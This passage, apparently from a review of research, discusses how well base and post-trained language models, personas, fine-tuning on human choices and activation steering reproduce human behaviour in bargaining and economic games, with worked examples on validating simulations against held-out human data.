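This does not contradict the evidence in favour of base models. Guiomar and colleagues compared the same models with more and less reasoning. They use "Base" to mean that a model had to answer in a single token, not that it had no assistant training. People also came close to the best strategy in this task, so any improvement in a model's strategy was likely to bring it closer to theirs. In bargaining, people often turn down money because an offer seems unfair, and a model that reasons more carefully might do so less often.

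### Predicting a whole population

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict how many people in a group would choose each answer to a multiple-choice question. The questions came from 20 datasets on subjects including political opinions, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The models were not asked to predict what one person would do next.

The score compares a model's prediction with simply assuming that every option is equally popular:

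S = 100 × (1 − distance from the model to people / distance from equal shares to people)

With two options, the distance is the difference between the shares that choose the first one. Suppose 70% of people accept an offer. Assuming equal shares would be wrong by 20 points, so a model that predicts 60% acceptance is half as far off and scores 50. A model that predicts 90% is also wrong by 20 points and scores 0, while one that predicts 100% scores −50. (In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, to avoid dividing by zero.)

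Large post-trained models did better overall than their base versions. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 13.3 before instruction training and 27.6 after it. The best base model, OLMo-2 with 32 billion parameters, scored 15.9, and the best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Among smaller models, the base version was sometimes better.

Instruction training helped on questions where people mostly agreed and hurt on those where they disagreed widely. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when every answer is equally common. Across 13 pairs of models, training raised the score by up to 40 points on low-entropy questions. The benefit shrank steadily as entropy rose and disappeared at about 0.8, above which the base models did better.

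For a choice between accepting and refusing, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. If the same threshold applied to bargaining, a post-trained model would better predict responses to an even split, which nearly everyone accepts, while a base model would better predict responses to an offer that only 60% accept. Offers that divide people matter most to a researcher who wants to know how often talks will fail. SimBench did not test whether the threshold applies to bargaining, because none of its questions is part of a conversation.

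Hu and colleagues estimated that two opposite effects produced this pattern. Instruction training raised scores by 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed the task better, and lowered them by 1.7 points by making their predictions less varied.

The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers obtained predictions differently from the two kinds of model. They read the probability of each answer directly from base models. They asked post-trained models to write out percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another, because this gave much better results for those models than reading the probabilities.

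This matters for the other two studies, which read the probabilities from both kinds of model. A post-trained model might estimate that 40% of people would refuse an offer, yet put nearly all its probability on "accept" when it has to choose. Its probabilities would then understate how well it can predict what people do.

The right method depends on how the researcher will use the model. A researcher who wants a forecast can ask the model for percentages. In a simulated negotiation, the model normally generates its words and decisions one at a time, so the probabilities it assigns to them determine what happens. The evidence from Shapira and colleagues is more relevant to simulated negotiations than SimBench is.

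### Getting a base model to negotiate

A base model that predicts a real person's next decision well may still be bad at simulating a whole negotiation. In the prediction tests, the model always read a real transcript, so a mistake in one round did not affect the next. In a simulation, its mistakes become part of the history it reads, so the negotiation may move further and further from what people would do.

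Base models also do not reliably follow instructions. If the prompt tells Ben not to pay more than $500, a post-trained model usually treats this as a rule. A base model treats it as the beginning of a document, which might continue with Ben losing his temper and paying $520. Real people sometimes do that too, but a researcher needs to know whether the model is imitating human weakness or ignoring the limit. This is a concern because, in experiments by Liu and colleagues, base models contributed to a common pot almost as often when contributing cost three times as much.

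It is also difficult to get answers in a usable form. Shapira and colleagues ended each prompt with the start of a structured record whose next item had to be the decision. With this format, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid answers. With a simple cue such as "Answer:", the share fell below 10%. A phrase such as "The decision is:" worked slightly better, but left too few pairs for a comparison. Most of the probability went to other continuations, so a simulation with such prompts would often produce no clear decision.

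Long conversations make this harder because a base model isn't trained to stop after one party's turn. It may write Anna's reply as well as Ben's, add a narrator's comment, or finish the negotiation and start an unrelated text. Software can cut off the output when the next speaker's name appears, but it cannot easily bring a conversation that has drifted off topic back to the price of the bicycle. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Binz and colleagues faced this problem, because their models never wrote dialogue.

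Researchers also have a limited choice of base models. Developers of the leading closed models rarely release the base versions, so all 120 pairs in Shapira and colleagues' study came from models that anyone can download. Binz and colleagues note that even the latest generations of Qwen, whose developer publishes many of its models, have no large base versions. Their best predictor of human behavior was therefore the 72-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5, an older generation.

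Using a base model may therefore mean using a smaller or older one. In SimBench, scores rose with model size and, among eight models, correlated closely with performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94). In a large post-trained model, knowledge of a labour dispute or a banking rule could make up for some of the damage from assistant training.

A researcher could also combine the two kinds of model, using a post-trained model to write the messages and propose prices, and a base model to read the transcript and estimate the probability that the party accepts. The *GLEE* transcripts already resemble this arrangement, since a language model wrote one side of each conversation and base models predicted the person's responses. The combination would need testing against people, because it would not correct the post-trained model's offers, and the base model's acceptance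 rate could still be too high or too low.

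## Whether personas and other steering correct the bias

Base models are awkward to use in negotiations, so many researchers prefer to steer a post-trained model towards human behaviour. The easiest way is with a persona prompt, such as one that tells simulated buyers to be selfish if they concede too much.

A correction can aim to match roughly how often people refuse offers, or to match which people refuse them. Suppose 30 of 100 human buyers refuse to pay $490 for Anna's bicycle, and nearly all of those 30 have low incomes. A persona that makes every simulated buyer refuse 30% of the time gets the average right. But a researcher who used it to study whether the price shuts out poorer buyers would wrongly find no difference between rich and poor.

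### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) gave models greedy, fair or selfless roles in a version of the ultimatum game. The proposer offers a split of $10. If the responder refuses, the proposer makes another offer, and after five refusals both get nothing. Six models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek played every pairing of roles ten times under each of five reasoning instructions, for a total of 2,700 games.

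The researchers compared the agents with the shares they expected from people of each type:

| Role | Proposer's opening demand | Responder's share of the final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | at least 70% | at least 60% |
| Fair | 50% | 50% |
| Selfless | at most 30% | at most 40% |

Before each move, the agent chose a strategy from a list, such as proposing "greedily" or "very generously". These choices usually fitted the role. Greedy agents opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair agents with a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless agents with a generous one in 740 of 899.

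The deals fitted the roles less well. Greedy proposers ended with 60–64% of the money on average, less than the 70% that Yadav and colleagues expected. Selfless agents also missed their expected shares. Two greedy agents still reached a deal in 93.7% of games, more often than two selfless agents did. The researchers suggest that training for cooperation limits how fully a model can play an extreme role.

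An earlier version of the paper reported that greedy proposers came closer to the expected behaviour when they departed from greedy strategies. Yadav and colleagues corrected this in October 2026. The analysis had compared greedy agents' greedy proposals with their generous ones, but no greedy agent had opened with a proposal it called generous. The software gave this empty category an average error of zero, which counted as a perfect score. In the corrected analysis, agents almost always came closer to the expected shares when they followed strategies that suited their roles.

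### Did the greedy agents give in?

The shortfall is weaker evidence of a prosocial or agreeable bias than it appears, because it comes from comparing final deals (60–64%) with a standard for a proposer's opening demand (70%). A greedy person could open by demanding $8 and settle for $6 after meeting resistance.

Two greedy agents also cannot both get the shares the standards require, because 70% and 60% add up to 130%. If they refuse to compromise, both get nothing, which a greedy person would not want.

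The high agreement rate, 93.7%, has the same problem. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer in the fifth and final round, so two selfish players who understood the game would always reach a deal. To show that the rate is too high, someone would have to run the same game with people. Yadav and colleagues had no human players of their own and set the expected shares themselves, based on earlier research.

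The paper's figures for opening demands are hard to reconcile. In the corrected analysis, the demands that greedy agents labelled greedy or very greedy missed the 70% standard by only a few cents on average, assuming the few they labelled fair were even splits. But in a separate regression, greedy proposers' opening error was 62 cents higher than fair proposers'.

In a smaller test with newer models, Yadav and colleagues ran ten games per condition with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 nano. Their scores show that, against fair and greedy responders, the greedy Claude proposer opened by demanding at least 70%. The offers these responders refused were worth about $2.50 to them on average. The proposer then usually split the money evenly in the fifth round, when another refusal would have left both sides with nothing. Yadav and colleagues describe this behavior as offering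 an even split.

With a selfless responder, the same greedy proposer kept about $9 in the first round, so its role didn't stop it from taking most of the money when the responder allowed it. The even split in the last round could come from a habit of sharing, but it could also be a reasonable response to the risk of a fifth refusal after four failed offers. Telling the proposer that the responder will accept anything in the last round would help separate these explanations.

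The selfless role could produce behaviour that hardly any person would show. When two selfless copies of Claude played without extra reasoning instructions, the proposer offered all $10 in every round, and the responder refused four times before accepting the fifth offer. This happened in all ten games. GPT-5.4 nano's selfless proposers reached a deal with fair responders in only 30% of games without extra reasoning instructions, although the role should have made agreement easier.

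The original six models also played with instructions to reason about their own goals, the other player's goals, or both. These instructions seemed to bring behaviour closer to the expected shares, but by no more than 26 cents out of $10. Most of these effects were no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for similarities between games played under the same conditions. The effects of the roles were larger, and most remained significant after this adjustment.

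Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a base model, so they cannot say whether assistant training caused the shortfall. If it did, a base model given the same greedy role should hold out for more, provided it could follow the rules.

### Selfish characters and selfish people

In earlier research, *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024), GPT-3.5 played the dictator game and the repeated prisoner's dilemma in altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish roles. Its choices fit these roles to some extent, especially in the dictator game, which involves a single decision. In the repeated game, Phelps and Russell found some evidence that cooperative characters adjusted to their partner's choices.

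Phelps and Russell also describe an experiment by John Horton, who told GPT-3 models "You only care about your own payoff". Newer versions became less willing to give up a small sum to help another player, while older versions did not change. A model can therefore follow a persona's instructions without simulating how a person decides, since no one told the selfish people in human experiments to be selfish.

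Ou and colleagues made a closer comparison in the trust game. They had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play as selfish or unselfish people, and classed human participants as selfish if they gave less than 5 of 50 units in a separate dictator game and unselfish if they gave at least 15. Each group made up about 30% of the participants.

The table shows the share of their points that receivers returned in the one-shot game:

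| | Selfish | Unselfish |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 20% |
| Bard | 17% | 37% |
| Claude | 0% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7% | 50% |

People who had kept nearly everything in the dictator game repaid trust almost as well as people who had shared. The chatbots exaggerated this difference, ChatGPT-4 by a factor of about twenty. A single game may measure a person's selfishness poorly, which would make the human gap look smaller than it is. But a researcher who used the roles to represent these two groups would still have greatly overestimated how differently they behave.

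The roles slightly widened the overall gaps between chatbots and people. Behavior in the same role could also vary with the format of the game. As a selfish sender, Claude passed on 20% of its points in the one-shot game and 66% in the first round of a six-round game. When a die roll could end the repeated game early, it passed on 18%.

Giving chatbot senders a role also did little to make them react to receivers as people do. Selfish and unselfish people passed on different amounts, but when a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, both groups passed on 13 to 14 points more in the next round. Selfish and unselfish roles changed how much the chatbots passed on, but the largest such increase by any chatbot with one of these roles was about 2 points. In a longer negotiation, a simulated seller with this fault might start with a realistic price and then ignore how the buyer behaves.

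### Personality in a dispute about a jersey

More detailed personas describe a whole personality. In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues tested whether personality affects simulated disputes the same way it affects human ones. They used 248 conversations in which pairs of people played the buyer and seller of a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong jersey, and the two argue over a refund, their negative reviews of each other, and who should apologise.

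The researchers simulated the same dispute with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They described each agent with 15 adjectives, three for each of the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They took the mix of personalities from the human data, so agreeable and anxious people were about as common in the simulation as in that data. They could then test whether each personality type behaved like its human counterpart.

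More agreeable agents scored lower in all three models, by 4.4 points per unit of agreeableness in GPT-4o mini, 2.5 in Claude and 4.5 in Gemini. In the paper's example, the issues are worth 100 points in total. No personality trait significantly predicted people's scores.

Among people, neuroticism mattered more for outcomes than any other trait. People high in neuroticism were less likely to accept an offer (each additional unit multiplied the odds by about 0.77), and their partners were more likely to accept one. None of the three models reproduced this pattern.

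The agreeableness result appeared in every model and is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The neuroticism result is less certain because the researchers tested ten traits (five for each party) against three outcomes, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results in thirty tests. The two neuroticism effects are also probably the same effect measured from each side, since when one party accepts an offer, the other party usually made it.

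Agreeable agents may have scored lower partly because of how the study assigned values to the issues. In the human data, agreeable people cared more about the apology, so Kwon and colleagues made it worth more to agreeable agents. They assigned the values of the other issues at random. Giving every agent the same values and changing only the adjectives would test whether this difference affected the scores.

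Making agents less agreeable to correct an agreeable bias would probably raise their scores, which might bring the average closer to the human one. But it would also build in a link between agreeableness and poor deals that did not appear in these human disputes.

Kwon and colleagues also used a model to label each turn of the conversations. Cooperative turns included proposals, concessions and statements of what a party needed, and competitive turns included threats and appeals to rules or rights. The table shows how often speakers answered a cooperative turn with another, and how often they escalated by answering a non-competitive turn with a competitive one.

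| | Returned cooperation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.8% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 41.7% |

Claude looks too agreeable on both measures. GPT-4o mini returned cooperation more often than people but also escalated almost twice as often, so an instruction to be tougher could reduce the first fault and worsen the second. People usually started by arguing about the facts. All three models began conceding earlier than people did and continued throughout the conversation.

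### Personas in the large prediction studies

The studies above judged personas by how agents behaved. Two of the large comparisons of base and post-trained models instead tested whether personas help a model predict real people's choices, and found little benefit.

Shapira and colleagues told base and post-trained models to play a selfish person when predicting choices in bargaining and negotiation. Base models predicted better in 100 comparisons and post-trained models in 6, compared with 101 and 5 without a persona. Naive, expert, fair-minded and emotional personas gave similar results. The post-trained models should have caught up if assistant training had only made them assume too much kindness and the word "selfish" had corrected this.

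However, the study scored predictions by correlation, so the selfish persona could have made the predicted number of acceptances match the human number without changing the score. The result therefore concerns the second aim, and shows that the persona did not help post-trained models match base models at predicting which offers people would accept.

Binz and colleagues tested personas based on real participants. Before each transcript, they added a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. This had almost no effect on prediction (Cohen's d from −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a participant's age should help.

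Personas may matter more in a simulation than they did in this test. The models here could read the person's earlier choices in the same session, and turning down three risky bets reveals more about someone's attitude to risk than their age does. A simulated negotiation usually starts with no such record, so the persona is the model's only information about the person.

Personal details might also improve a simulation's results for a population without improving them for individuals. Binz and colleagues note that earlier studies found personas useful for populations. If young people refuse low offers slightly more often than old people, adding ages could make the distribution of simulated refusals more realistic while barely helping to predict what any one person will do. That may be enough for a researcher who wants only the overall rate of impasse, but not for one who wants to know how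 a particular union official will respond to an offer.

### Training on human choices

A more thorough correction is to train the model further on what people did. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model further trained on transcripts from psychology experiments, on experiments left out of that training. Centaur predicted people's responses better than the model it came from, with an average effect of 0.28 (standard error 0.10).

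The gain is more than twice the average loss of 0.11 that the same study found from training models to follow instructions. Its standard error is also large, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Still, the result shows that further training does not have to make a model less human-like; the effect depends on what the training rewards.

The difference from training on approval is easy to see with one offer. Suppose people accept it 84% of the time, and the model predicts acceptance with probability p. Training on their choices tries to minimise the average of

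−0.84 × ln(p) − 0.16 × ln(1 − p)

This is 0.44 when p is 0.84, 0.52 when p is 0.95 and 0.75 when p is 0.99. It is lowest when p is exactly 0.84, so the training pushes the model toward the human rate of refusal. When training rewards the more popular answer instead, only the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far p rises.

In principle, training on human choices can also serve both aims. If people refuse low offers far more often than high ones, the model has to learn that difference to get its best score. It would also have to learn any difference between rich and poor buyers, as long as the transcripts include enough of both and describe them.

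Binz and colleagues do not report Centaur's gain for bargaining separately, so it could be larger or smaller than the overall gain. Like the tests of base models, these tests used real transcripts, so Centaur never had to run a negotiation itself. A model for simulated bargaining would need training on what people say and offer as well as what they accept. The full collection of jersey disputes, with 4,061 participants, could supply some of this data, but a model trained only on those disputes might learn little about how people bargain over wages.

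### Steering a model's internal activations

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour from the inside, without retraining it or changing the prompt. As a model reads text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, the researcher records these numbers while the model reads examples of generous behaviour, does the same with selfish examples, and subtracts one average from the other:

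v = (average activations for generous examples) − (average activations for selfish examples)

During the simulation, the researcher then replaces the activations h at some stage of the model's processing with

h − αv

where α sets the strength. A larger α should make the model more selfish, if v really captures generosity.

This method has some advantages over a persona. The researcher can adjust its strength gradually, whereas a precise degree of selfishness is hard to describe in words. The adjustment also applies at every step, while a model may drift away from a role described at the start of a long conversation. However, the method requires access to the model's internal workings, which companies usually do not give for their leading models. The difference between the two sets of examples may also include things other than generosity, such as politeness, so subtracting it could make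 a simulated seller rude without making her bargain harder.

The persona studies discussed here cannot show whether steering would work better than personas. Yadav and colleagues, for example, changed only the prompts and left internal mechanisms to later research. Even if steering brought a model's average gift to the human level, the gifts could still vary much less than people's, so matching the average would not be enough for simulated bargaining.

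Steering can also match an average while getting the individual decisions wrong. Imagine that people nearly always accept $50 out of $100 but usually refuse $10, while a model accepts almost everything. Suppose also that steering reduces the odds of acceptance by the same factor for every offer. (The odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing.) Dividing them by about 5 gives the right average if the three offers are equally common:

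| Offer | People accept | Model accepts | Steered model accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 95% | 90% | 65% |
| $30 | 65% | 88% | 60% |
| $10 | 20% | 86% | 55% |
| Average | 60% | 88% | 60% |

The steered model refuses too many good offers and too few bad ones, and these errors cancel out in its overall acceptance rate. In a new setting where every offer is $10, it would accept 55% of the time, while people would accept only 20% of the time. Where every offer is $50, it would refuse too often. A persona that made the model uniformly tougher would fail in the same way, because the original fault was that the model's decisions hardly depended on the size of the offer.

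### Tuning on one game and testing on another

The trust-game results make it possible to check this problem with real figures. Suppose a researcher wants simulated receivers to return 17% of their points on average, as people did in the one-shot game. The researcher could give some of them the selfish role and the rest the unselfish role, and adjust the mix until the average is right. For ChatGPT-4, this takes 77% selfish receivers and 23% unselfish ones:

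0.77 × 7% + 0.23 × 50% = 17%

The table applies each chatbot's mix to the first round of the six-round game, using the averages that Ou and colleagues report for each role:

| | Selfish receivers in the mix | Returned in the one-shot game | Returned in the six-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 77% | 17% | 27% |
| Claude | 55% | 17% | 13% |
| Bard | 100% | 17% | 9% |

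All three mixes fit the first game perfectly but returned too little in the second. People returned twice as much when they knew they would meet the same partner again, but none of the mixes doubled its returns, and two returned less.

The tuning still helped in one case. Without any role, ChatGPT-4 returned 51% in the six-round game, 17 points more than people, so the mix cut its error to 7 points. For Claude and Bard, which had returned between 17% and 21% without a role, the mix made the error larger. A researcher who had looked only at the one-shot game could not have known which of these would happen. (The calculation is approximate, because selfish receivers in the experiment always played against selfish senders, and unselfish receivers against unselfish ones.)

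The second game provides held-out data, which are human results that the researcher did not use to adjust the simulation. Without such data, a good fit shows little, because a researcher who tries enough prompts will probably find one that produces the desired number. In Andric's simulated policy talks, giving one model a notebook raised its agreement rate from zero to nearly 100%, and some prompt in between might produce any rate a researcher wanted.

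To test whether a persona works in new situations, the researcher has to hold out whole situations, adjusting the persona on some and predicting the results of others before looking at them. Suppose instead that a hundred pairs of people bargain over a bicycle, and the researcher adjusts the persona using fifty pairs and checks it against the other fifty. This would show whether the fit to the first fifty was partly luck, but not whether the persona works for a lease or a wage dispute, or even for a bicycle with different reservation values.

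The check should also cover more than the rate of agreement, because a simulation could get that rate right while its prices are wrong or the wrong people walk away. Other useful comparisons between real and simulated bargainers are how often they accept offers of each size, how widely their final prices vary, and how each type of person fares. A persona such as "a tenant with little money" should be compared with real tenants who have little money, rather than with the average of all tenants.

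Small samples limit how much such a test can detect. If 30% of fifty held-out human negotiations end in impasse, the true rate could be between about 17% and 43%. A persona that produced impasses 20% of the time would pass the test, although it might produce a third fewer impasses than people do. With 200 negotiations, the range would narrow to about 24% to 36%, and the same persona would fail.
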